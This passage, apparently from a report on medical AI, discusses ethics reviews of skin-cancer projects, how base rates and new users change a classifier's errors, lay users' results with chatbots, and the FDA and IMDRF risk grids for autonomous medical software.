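| Patient representative | Only the patient can judge whether the harm is small |
| Useful evidence | Interviews with people who have had a harmless mole removed |
| Who decides | The project's clinical lead |
| Decision | None until the interviews are finished |

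Z-Inspection then restates each issue in the terms of the EU guidelines, which helps people from different fields compare their findings. The record should also keep the plain description, because an engineer can do more about "clinicians don't know which decision this score is for" than about "transparency versus human agency".

The developers make the final decision, since Z-Inspection produces recommendations and does not approve or reject a system. This is reasonable because the developers will be accountable for the product, but it also allows them to ignore the recommendations. To prevent this, they should name the person who will decide before the first meeting is held, and that person should respond in writing to every issue, including those they reject. The developers should also agree in advance that some findings would end the project, such as a finding that the system would not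 improve any decision.

A comment changes the purpose only if it changes the task, users, patients, setting, independence or measure of success. For exAID, the comments could have led to these changes:

| Comment | Change to the purpose |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists remove too many harmless moles | The task is to decide whether to remove a mole, and success means fewer needless removals |
| Screening leads to overdiagnosis | The system is only for moles that a dermatologist already finds suspicious |
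| Patients could be alone with a frightening result | Only dermatologists use the system |
| The training images show only lighter skin | The system is not for darker skin until the developers have tested it there |

A revised purpose might then be:

> Dermatologists use the system to decide whether to remove a mole, check it again in three months or leave it alone. They use it on dermatoscope images of moles they already find suspicious, in adults with lighter skin. With the system, they remove at least 20% fewer harmless moles and miss no more melanomas than without it.

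This statement is an illustration with a made-up 20% figure, but a trial could show that it is false. It would not satisfy everyone. The dermatologists would still remove harmless melanomas, because nobody can tell which ones are harmless. The population health experts could also object that it leaves out the patients most likely to die of melanoma. Their objection should stay in the record, along with a date by which the developers will collect images of darker skin.

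### A skin cancer project that asked the public

In the exAID workshops, experts spoke for patients, whereas Ziethmann, Stieler and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing trust and agency*, asked members of the public directly. Their project, OCTOLAB, is developing AI for basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. The AI analyses skin scans to find the type, thickness and edges of a tumour, and the results help set the laser that treats it.

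Thirteen people in Augsburg, Germany, responded to posters and flyers and took part in a single focus group of about two hours. After an introduction to AI, they discussed three scenarios: doctors using the system, trained nurses using it, and people buying the device to use at home.

The participants were fairly comfortable with AI as a second opinion on a diagnosis, but more sceptical about letting it recommend treatment ("God forbid", said one). They worried that doctors under time pressure would trust it blindly. Some did not mind being unable to see how the AI reached its conclusions, because they can't see how a doctor thinks either. But participants wanted to know what data the developers had used to train it, and several wanted to be able to refuse it without any disadvantage. Some feared that the home scenario would leave rich people with good doctors while everyone else had to diagnose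 themselves. One participant asked whether the AI would examine people with symptoms or look for disease in people without symptoms, a question close to the exAID dispute about screening.

The project team then returned to these comments repeatedly in its design discussions. It added the topic of automation bias to doctors' training and decided to show heatmaps and confidence scores so that doctors and patients could question a recommendation. It also chose to train the system with active learning, in which the system selects images for doctors to label. Other ideas, such as separate models for different skin types, seem to have got no further than discussion.

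None of these changes affected the purpose. The scepticism about treatment came closest to challenging it, because recommending treatment is half of what OCTOLAB is for. The team suspects that participants imagined a treatment with no doctor involved. It wants to explain the doctor's role more clearly but has not yet decided how else to respond. The team may well be right, but any developer who would rather not change the purpose could say that the public has misunderstood. The team could easily check by describing the doctor's role in full to another group and asking again.

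The participants who wanted to refuse the AI also got less than they asked for. A heatmap may help a patient dispute a recommendation, but it doesn't guarantee equally good care without the AI.

It is hard to know how much difference the focus group made. Heatmaps and confidence scores are common in medical imaging, so the team might have added them anyway. The clearest effect is the new training on automation bias. The group was small and entirely white, and its members had probably volunteered because AI interested them. They were not patients with basal cell carcinoma, and they rarely talked about the disease. Ziethmann and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the study as exploratory.

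### Does early review work?

There is little evidence that reviewing a purpose early leads to better care. The exAID paper measures no outcomes, such as the number of needless removals, and doesn't even compare the quality of the design before and after the workshops. Several of exAID's developers co-wrote the paper, so its favourable assessment of the process is not independent.

Another weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is the lack of a patient group. The team planned to involve patients in the next phase. Until then, they relied on published research about patients, which had mixed findings. In one survey, 75% of patients said they would recommend an AI system for skin cancer to family and friends. Another study found that people resist medical AI even when it performs better than doctors. Developers can't learn from research like this what patients would think of a particular tool.

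Good figures on how often participation changes a project's goals are hard to find. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, provides indirect evidence. Of the 26 papers it found that used explainable AI for skin cancer, 17 used image-based explanations, while only eight used written explanations based on concepts that dermatologists know. This might mean that many teams choose explanations that are easy to generate rather than ones that fit how doctors think. The evidence is weak, though, because dermatologists may like the images, and the review counted features rather than goals.

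Some projects involve users but never discuss the purpose with them. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had 16 health professionals try a prototype that summarises data from wearables and other home devices for people at risk of heart disease. An earlier round with five professionals and six people who track their own health had shaped the dashboard. For example, two of the professionals confirmed that a year of data would be useful. Participants in the main study raised concerns about privacy and overreliance, but the researchers had already decided what the tool was for. This kind of consultation can improve a product a lot, but it is unlikely to reveal that the product is solving the wrong problem.

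Z-Inspection puts the purpose up for discussion, but it doesn't always produce a new one. In the diabetes project, the medical group found that nobody had specified who would use the tool, at what point in a patient's care, or for which decisions. The group warned that it could become "an attractive visualization without a defined decision context". Beuthan and colleagues recommended defining the uses and planned a study with users, but they did not settle on a purpose. None of their three working groups represented patients. Two of the tool's developers were in the medical group, which might have made it awkward for the group to conclude that nobody needed the tool.

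*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) argues that Z-Inspection's strength is that it resists simplification, and that using it in healthcare has led to systems that fit ethical principles better and to more trust among stakeholders. It supports this with a 2022 paper by Zicari and colleagues, who developed the process. More trust is not clearly a good sign, because, as the exAID reviewers themselves warned, the public and clinicians might trust an AI system that does more harm than good.

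An early review can find problems, although it cannot measure patient outcomes before a system has any patients. The exAID review found a serious problem that the engineers had not addressed. Three video workshops cost little compared with a clinical trial of a tool that turns out to increase overdiagnosis. *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* also cites research in which involving patients in the design of health services improved their experience of care, although designing a service differs from choosing what a model should do.

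This defence works only if the developers act on what they learn. They could make that easy to check by publishing the purpose before and after the review, with a reason for each change, and comparing the product with the revised purpose a year later. Nobody outside the project can make this comparison for exAID, because the developers never published the revised purpose.

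## How new patients or new users change a model's errors

If a company sells an unchanged model for different patients or to different users, the model can be wrong more often. With new patients, much of the change in errors follows from arithmetic.

A hypothetical skin-cancer classifier flags pictures of moles as possible melanomas or clears them, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Its makers tested it in a specialist clinic, where 10% of the patients had melanoma. They now want to sell it to general practices, where 1% of the patients with a worrying mole have melanoma, and later to people at home, where only 0.1% do.

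### The same classifier in three places

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 10,000 people in each place would get these results:

| | Specialist clinic | General practice | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with melanoma | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| True positives | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| False negatives | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| False positives | 1,800 | 1,980 | 1,998 |
| True negatives | 7,200 | 7,920 | 7,992 |
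| Positive predictive value | 33% | 4.3% | 0.45% |

The number of false positives hardly changes, because most people in all three places have no melanoma. But the number of true positives falls by a factor of 100. A flag in the clinic means a one in three chance of melanoma, while the same flag at home means about a one in 220 chance.

The false negatives fall too, and a salesperson could truthfully advertise that the home version misses only one melanoma in 10,000 users. That figure is low largely because melanoma is rare among home users, and an app that told all 10,000 they were fine would miss only ten.

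### Net benefit

Whether a positive predictive value of 4.3% is good enough depends on how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed melanoma. Net benefit is a formula that combines the two:

> Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of people tested. The decision threshold, t, is the chance of melanoma at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile. A doctor with a threshold of 5% accepts 19 needless biopsies for each melanoma found. A false positive therefore counts 1/19 as much as a true positive, which is the value of t/(1 − t) when t is 5%.

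If everyone the classifier flags gets a biopsy, its net benefit in the clinic is 0.09 − 0.18/19, or about 0.081, equivalent to finding 805 melanomas in 10,000 people with no needless biopsies. In general practice, its net benefit is −0.001, slightly worse than the zero net benefit of testing nobody, and at home it is −0.010.

It also has to beat the opposite policy, which is to biopsy everyone. The table compares the two policies for a team with a threshold of 5% and for one with a threshold of 1%:

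| | Specialist clinic | General practice | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 5%, biopsy flagged moles | 0.081 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| t = 5%, biopsy everyone | 0.053 | −0.042 | −0.052 |
| t = 1%, biopsy flagged moles | 0.088 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| t = 1%, biopsy everyone | 0.091 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

A team whose design goal is to miss as few melanomas as possible might recommend a biopsy for anyone with more than a 1% chance of melanoma, which means accepting 99 needless biopsies for each melanoma found. At this threshold, the classifier becomes useful in general practice. In the clinic, however, it becomes slightly worse than a biopsy for everyone, because 100 of the 7,300 patients it clears have a melanoma. Their 1.4% risk is above the team's threshold.

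A quicker way to reach the same conclusions is to check whether t, the lowest chance of melanoma that justifies a biopsy, lies between the chance of melanoma after a clear result and the chance after a flag. The classifier is worth using only if it does. The range is 1.4% to 33% in the clinic, 0.13% to 4.3% in general practice, and roughly 0.01% to 0.45% at home. The app would therefore suit only home users who accept more than 200 needless biopsies for each melanoma found.

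The makers could still fix the general practice version by raising the score at which the classifier flags a mole. If that gave a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, the net benefit at a 5% threshold would rise from −0.001 to 0.004, although the classifier would miss 30 melanomas instead of 10. They could also have the flag lead to a dermatologist's appointment instead of a biopsy. A false positive would then do much less harm, which would justify a threshold below 5%, but dermatologists would need time for 2,070 appointments.

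Net benefit doesn't determine what the threshold t should be, and patients and doctors will disagree about it. A team should therefore calculate net benefit across a range of thresholds and check whether the conclusion changes.

### When the cases themselves are different

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in all three places, which they often don't. Sensitivity is an average over many kinds of melanoma, some easier to recognise than others, so it changes when the mix changes. Specificity depends in the same way on the mix of harmless moles. These changes are called spectrum effects.

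For example, the classifier might find 95% of melanomas that look typical but only 70% of the faint, early ones. Its sensitivity would then be 90% in the clinic if 80% of melanomas there look typical, but 85% in general practice if only 60% do.

Specificity, by contrast, could rise in general practice. Family doctors refer patients with odd-looking moles to the clinic, so the harmless moles there are unusually hard to tell from melanomas. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 75% of odd-looking harmless moles and 95% of plain ones. Its specificity would be 80% in the clinic if three quarters of the harmless moles there were odd-looking, and 90% in general practice if only a quarter were.

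With these figures, the classifier would miss 15 melanomas in general practice instead of 10 but produce 990 false positives instead of 1,980. Its net benefit at a 5% threshold would be about 0.003, so using it would now be better than not testing.

At home, both figures could easily get worse. *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* warns that spectrum effects would make self-diagnosis of melanoma less precise, but gives no estimate. One possible reason is that the exAID training images included no moles on the genitals, the nails or the lining of the mouth, and no skin with tattoos, piercings, scars or burns. A dermatologist can learn not to use the system on a mole inside a tattoo, but someone at home will probably photograph it anyway. If specificity at home fell to 70%, false positives would rise from 1,998 to 2,997.

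The makers can't work out the real figures by calculation alone, so they have to test the classifier in the new setting. This is expensive when the disease is rare. A study of 10,000 home users would include about ten melanomas, and the difference between missing one and missing three could be chance. To get 100 melanomas, the makers would need about 100,000 users. They would also have to follow the people the classifier clears, because they don't get biopsies and a missed melanoma might not show up for months.

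### Cancers that would never have done harm

The usual two-by-two accuracy table can't show overdiagnosis, the problem that the reviewers of exAID raised, so *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* calls for a third row. If half of the melanomas in the specialist clinic were harmless, and the classifier found both kinds equally well, the table would look like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
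|---|---|---|
| Melanoma that would do harm | 450 | 50 |
| Melanoma that would never do harm | 450 | 50 |
| No melanoma | 1,800 | 7,200 |

A two-by-two table would give the classifier 900 successes. This table gives it 450, because the other 450 people get a cancer diagnosis and an operation that do them no good. The two-by-two table would also record 50 failures for the people in the middle row whom the classifier clears, although they are better off being cleared.

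If the 450 overdiagnosed people count as false positives, the net benefit in the clinic falls from 0.081 to 0.033. Even 0.033 is probably too high, because learning that you have cancer is worse than having a needless biopsy.

No test can show which row a particular melanoma belongs in, so researchers can only estimate the totals for a whole population. The harmless share may well be larger at home, because people who check their skin regularly will tend to find slow-growing melanomas, since these stay on the skin for years without causing symptoms. A maker that moves its product from the clinic to the home should not assume that this share stays the same.

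### Comparing the classifier with current practice

So far the comparison has been with biopsying every mole or none, but family doctors already examine moles and do neither, so the system should also be compared with them. Under the four-case test in *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, a system passes if it reduces both false positives and false negatives, and fails if it increases both. If it reduces one and increases the other, the verdict depends on how much harm each kind of error causes.

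Suppose that family doctors, without the classifier, miss 20 of the 100 melanomas among their 10,000 patients and send 1,000 people for needless biopsies. The original classifier misses 10 melanomas but leads to 1,980 needless biopsies, which is 98 extra biopsies for each extra melanoma found. A team with a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 extra biopsies per extra melanoma and would reject the classifier, while a team with a 1% threshold accepts up to 99 and would narrowly approve it. Both teams have the same data and disagree only about how bad a missed melanoma is compared with a needless biopsy.

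The stricter version, which requires a higher score for a flag, misses 30 melanomas, 10 more than the doctors do, but leads to only 495 needless biopsies. It spares about 50 people a biopsy for each extra melanoma it misses. By the formula, the team with the 5% threshold should accept this trade. Many people on that team would still hesitate, because some patients would die of a melanoma that their doctor would have caught. Net benefit gives the same weight to a melanoma that the new system misses and one that doctors miss today, and whether it should is also a value judgement.

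A melanoma classifier could reduce both kinds of error and still increase overdiagnosis, if all the extra melanomas it found were harmless. The paper's reference standard is a laboratory examination of the tissue, which confirms that a mole is a melanoma but not that it would have done harm.

### The same model with a different user

A user decides what information a model gets and what to do with its answer, so new users can change the errors even if the patients stay the same. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of how much difference the user makes.

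Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best of five options for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each worked through one or two scenarios as if they were the patient. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group, which used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

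When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but people who used those models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used the models.

The gap was smaller for the choice of what to do. The models alone chose the best response 56.3% of the time, while people who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Even a user who followed the models' advice perfectly would often have made the wrong choice.

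The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when tested alone, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the user never mentioned further symptoms.

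Users were then poor at picking out the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

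Losses like these would compound in the home version of the skin classifier. Out of ten people with a melanoma, perhaps seven would photograph the right mole. The classifier would flag about six of the seven, and perhaps three of those six people would see a doctor. The app would then get only 30% of people with melanoma to a doctor, even though the classifier has a sensitivity of 90%.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam benchmark, covering the same medical conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then used language models to play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often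 than the human participants did, but they did poorly on different scenarios.

Giving a model to trained users does not guarantee good results either. The paper cites one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model barely improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

### Does the gap still exist with newer models?

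Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they tested are now badly out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that the company had phased out the model in the study and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. Current models surely do have better knowledge. But the old models already named a relevant condition almost every time they were given the whole scenario, so lack of knowledge can't explain most of the gap on that task. The researchers thought it unclear whether better models would help real users.

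The use of written scenarios is a more serious limitation. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford group that evaluates AI, pointed out in the same article that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone with real stomach pain can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to try hard than a participant paid £2.25. But real patients may be frightened or too ill to type much. The scenarios also covered common conditions, so the results may not hold for rare ones.

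Newer studies suggest that chatbots still often fail to ask for the information they need. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on messages from patients. When a message contained too little information to judge, the models often gave advice for a non-urgent problem instead of asking a question. They also tended to treat urgent cases as less urgent than they were, and minor complaints as more urgent.

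Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, found something similar in July 2026 with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message. In one, a patient who has been vomiting suggests food poisoning and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. Together, these details could mean a life-threatening emergency. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

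A short instruction to begin with the most important questions reduced this to 0 of 12. Even so, only one of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about long-term illness or medication. Without the instruction, the models corrected dangerous plans eight of the nine times a patient mentioned one. The study ran only four cases, once each and with no human users, so it can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

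Information that a user passes on can also mislead a model. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated a health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers varied 60 cases written by clinicians to get 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough. Hua and colleagues add that in borderline cases its advice often changed, mostly towards less urgent care, if the message included family or friends playing down the symptoms. No members of the public took part in the test, so it shows how the chatbot responds to such messages but not how often people write them.

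The most encouraging evidence comes from people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average, and it made little difference whether they used standard medical questions or chose their own. The underlying model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is also old by now, so asking better questions improved accuracy without a better model.

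The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. This comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone. The study took its correct answers from diagnoses that participants said a clinician had given them, and only 1,228 participants reported one. Above all, the study didn't measure what people did after reading the chatbot's list. It shows how to get more information from users, but half of the problem in the Bean study was that people didn't use the correct answers they got.

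The exact percentages in the Bean study are probably out of date, but the newer studies don't show that the gap has closed, because none of them measured the decisions people made with a chatbot's help. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a much larger trial, was designed to measure this by comparing AI with ordinary web search in 6,360 people. It finished in July 2025, but its results have apparently not been published. For now, a company that wants to move a product from doctors to the public has to run such a test itself, with its intended users and the version it plans to sell.

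## How a change from advice to action alters the risk

When a model has more control over what happens next, the same number of errors can do more harm, because fewer people have a chance to stop them.

Suppose software suggests treatments for 1,000 patients and 50 of its suggestions are wrong. If a doctor checks every suggestion and corrects 30 of the errors, 20 patients get the wrong treatment. If the software orders the treatment itself, all 50 do. But the doctor may also reject good suggestions. If she replaces 40 of the 950 good ones with something worse, 60 patients get the wrong treatment, 10 more than if the software had acted alone. Automation bias could also weaken her review. If she corrects only five of the 50 errors, her review makes little difference, even though she is still responsible for the decision under the hospital's procedure.

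### The FDA's two-axis grid

In August 2026 the FDA suggested a grid for assessing this kind of risk in devices that use generative AI. The grid comes from the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is a discussion paper and not draft or final guidance. The horizontal axis is what the software does, and the vertical axis is how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe, as Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, explains. Crowell lists four positions on the horizontal axis:

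1. Non-directive information, such as a risk score for future cardiovascular events.
2. Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. Action that a clinician supervises.
4. Fully autonomous action.

"Action" is broader than it sounds. It includes assigning a diagnosis, as well as prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders.

Risk rises towards the upper right of the grid. The fullest account of the FDA's examples is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA. In the table, "lower" and "higher" compare outputs of the same kind:

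| Output | What the software does | Consequence if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Gives information | Lower |
| Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain | Gives information | Higher |
| How to adjust basal (long-acting) insulin | Gives information | Higher |
| A prescription of antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts | Lower |
| Orders for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke | Acts | Higher |

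These examples show that advice can be dangerous and that some actions are fairly safe. But the grid can't always determine which of two uses needs more evidence. For example, prescribing antibiotics for strep throat is further to the right than advising on insulin, but lower down.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is helpful but inexact. Less oversight makes harm more likely, but so does a higher error rate, which the grid does not include. An insulin adviser that is wrong once in 10,000 times has the same position on the grid as one that is wrong once in ten. This makes sense if the grid is meant to decide how much evidence a maker needs, since the error rate is part of what the evidence has to establish.

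The FDA is also considering a higher position for outputs that users can't check. Crowell gives the examples of laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing. A doctor can disagree with a suggested diagnosis after examining the patient, but if software calculates a blood sugar level from a sensor's signal, she may have nothing to compare it with. The FDA raises a similar concern about patients and asks about generalists who use a tool in place of specialists. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA connects this to existing US law on CDS, under which it also matters whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

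### Why a disclaimer does not make advice less directive

The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). An output can become more directive by being more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". The FDA therefore doubts that a maker could keep its product on the left of the grid by choosing its words carefully.

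Suppose a man with diabetes has had high blood sugar every morning for a week, and an app could show him any of these messages:

> Some people with high morning readings need a different dose of long-acting insulin.
>
> Your readings have been high for seven days. For someone on your dose, the usual next step is two more units.
>
> Take two more units tonight.

The second message doesn't tell the patient to do anything, but he will probably do the same thing he would have done after reading the third. If two units of insulin is too much, his blood sugar could fall dangerously in the night either way. A regulator who looked only for instructions would miss this risk.

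Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't help much, because the man takes his insulin tonight and his next appointment might be three weeks away. The disclaimer would make him safer if he called the doctor first, but the grid covers what happens when someone relies on the output. Withholding the new dose until a nurse approves it would keep him from acting on it unchecked, which a disclaimer can't do.

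Conversations make this harder, because a chatbot can start with general information and become more directive with every reply. Someone who asks what causes high blood sugar in the morning might be discussing tonight's dose ten messages later. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess conversations as they would realistically unfold, which is stricter than checking single answers.

The FDA is also considering both missed emergencies and false alarms when software decides who needs urgent care. An app could catch every heart attack by sending everyone with chest pain to hospital. Hall Render lists the harms of doing so: unnecessary care, strain on resources, anxious patients and, over time, less trust in the app. If people learn to ignore its warnings, the app will also stop helping the few who are having a heart attack.

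### The older international grid

IMDRF published a similar grid in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). One axis is how important the information is to a decision about care, and the other is how serious the patient's situation or condition is. Together they give a category from I, the lowest, to IV:

| Condition | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
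| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Software informs care if it sets out options or gathers information. It drives care if it guides the next test or treatment, or helps with triage or diagnosis. It treats or diagnoses if people will use its output to act immediately or soon.

The vertical axes look alike but can lead to different ratings. Acne is not usually serious, so software that recommends acne drugs would get a low IMDRF category. But some acne drugs cause severe birth defects if a woman takes them while pregnant, so a wrong recommendation could do severe harm. The FDA's axis is better here because it measures the harm from the error rather than from the disease.

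The grids also differ on autonomy. In the 2014 grid, a diagnosis that a doctor confirms before treatment can be in the same column as one that no doctor sees, while the FDA separates supervised from autonomous action. IMDRF has since added autonomy to its own list of features that affect risk, but as a separate consideration, not a new column.

The older IMDRF grid has the advantage of assigning a category to each combination of row and column, while the FDA's grid only shows the direction in which risk increases. IMDRF also had a fixed rule that a serious condition counts as critical when laypeople use software for it without support from a specialised professional. The FDA is still asking whether it should do something similar.

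### Objections to the FDA's grid

The FDA received more than 500 widely varied comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, submitted one of the more detailed ones. It supports the two axes in principle but has four main objections.

The Chamber thinks the FDA gives makers and reviewers no consistent basis for judging how directive a device's output is. It agrees that a disclaimer doesn't make an output less directive, but asks what does. Two companies with nearly identical insulin apps could reach different answers, and an FDA reviewer would have no standard for deciding which company was right. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples from many areas of medicine.

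The second objection is to sharp lines. If a small change in how a company describes its device leads to much heavier requirements, companies will design their products around the line rather than the risk. This seems right, but it conflicts with the first objection, because objective criteria tend to create sharp lines. For example, a rule that any output with a specific dose is action-directing would be easy to apply, but companies would respond by giving narrow dose ranges. Worked examples without a strict rule might be the best compromise.

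Third, the Chamber doesn't want the grid to become an unofficial classification system. US law already sorts devices into three classes and has rules for which route to market each device takes. The Chamber would use the grid only to manage risk and decide how much evidence a device needs. Covington points out that nobody knows how the grid maps onto the three classes. It adds that the FDA hasn't explained how much scrutiny each region of the grid would get, or which software counts as a device.

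Fourth, the Chamber objects to treating tools for patients as riskier just because patients use them. A tool that collects questions for someone's next appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a drug today. The Chamber would instead consider how the output leads to clinical action, including who reviews it first and how urgent the matter is. This is a better test than whether the user is a patient. Still, the randomised study by Bean and colleagues found that people did much worse with a chatbot's help than the chatbot did alone, so it seems reasonable to ask makers of patient tools for evidence that their users do better.

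Groups representing healthcare providers want tech companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is stronger towards the right of the grid, because a doctor can't catch an error in an output she never sees. It is weaker when clinicians use a product for something its maker warned against.

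There isn't much experience to test the grid against. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics describes one product with a language model, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. But it says UpDoc is a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the two accounts may differ only in what they count as regulated use of generative AI.

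The FDA wrote its grid for generative AI, but both axes also help explain what happened with older kinds of AI, which have a longer record. In the cases below, three imaging systems and an insurance forecast were given new roles.

### Stroke alerts that doctors used as diagnoses

Many severe strokes happen because a clot blocks one of the large arteries in the brain. Doctors can often remove the clot, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. In 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, software from Viz.ai that checks CT scans for these blockages and sends an alert to a specialist's phone when it finds a possible blockage. Radiologists still read every scan, whether or not the software sends an alert.

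The FDA's summary of its decision reports a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of about 90%, from a study of 300 scans. Suppose a hospital uses software with these figures on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a blockage. The software sends alerts for 88 of the 100, and those patients may get treatment sooner. The other 12 wait for the radiologist, as they would have without the software. The software also sends 90 false alerts, each of which takes a specialist a few minutes. For this purpose, the software is useful even though it misses about one blockage in eight.

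In April 2022 the FDA wrote to healthcare providers about this type of software in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*. Real-world data suggested that some providers didn't know what the software was for. The FDA reminded them that it only helps to prioritise scans, and that they should not use it to diagnose a blockage or rule one out. It warned that doing so could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death.

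In the example, 822 people get no alert; 810 of them have no blockage and 12 do. If a doctor made this mistake, those 12 would lose the safeguard that made the misses acceptable, and some of them would lose the chance to have the clot removed. A doctor might make the mistake because the absence of an alert is right 98.5% of the time, which might seem good enough at three in the morning with no radiologist in the building.

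The task had changed from deciding which scan to read first to deciding whether a patient has a blockage. The new hazard was that doctors might stop looking when there was no alert. The original evidence showed that alerts reached specialists sooner and were usually right, but it didn't show that doctors could safely do without a radiologist when there was no alert. The evidence also covered only certain arteries. The FDA pointed out that the software may not assess every vessel, so a patient whose scan produced no alert could still have a blockage in an artery the software never checked.

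This change would move the software from category III to category IV in IMDRF's 2014 grid. It would also move the software up in the FDA's new grid, because relying on a wrong output would now have worse consequences. The change requires no new code, so a maker that monitors only its own software updates won't notice it.

Using such software to rule out blockages might still be a good idea in a hospital where the alternative is a tired junior doctor. But to know, someone would have to compare the software with that doctor on all the relevant arteries.

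### DERM without the second reader

In an earlier role, when DERM, the British skin cancer system, judged a lesion harmless, a dermatologist looked at the images before the patient was discharged. In its autonomous role, DERM discharges those patients itself. Moving from the first role to the second requires changing only how independently the system is meant to act.

Thomas and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked for the company, published results from two NHS hospitals in Frontiers in Medicine. Among 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, DERM's sensitivity for skin cancer was 96.0% to 97.6%, depending on the hospital and software version. A newer version correctly identified about 70% to 73% of harmless lesions, compared with 41% to 49% for the older one. The improvement matters for the autonomous role because only lesions that DERM judges harmless can lead to a discharge.

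Suppose DERM assesses 10,000 lesions, 600 of them cancers, with a sensitivity of 97%. It misses 18 cancers. If a dermatologist reviews the lesions that DERM classed as harmless and notices 12 of the missed cancers, six people go home with an undetected cancer. Removing that review would raise the number from six to 18.

This alone doesn't show that autonomy is a mistake, because dermatologists miss cancers too. If dermatologists working without DERM would miss 5% of the 600, they would send 30 people home with a cancer, and the autonomous system would be an improvement. It would also leave dermatologists more time for patients who need treatment. Autonomous DERM can be better than the old service but worse than DERM with a second reader, and a hospital that can't afford the second reader might reasonably choose the autonomous system.

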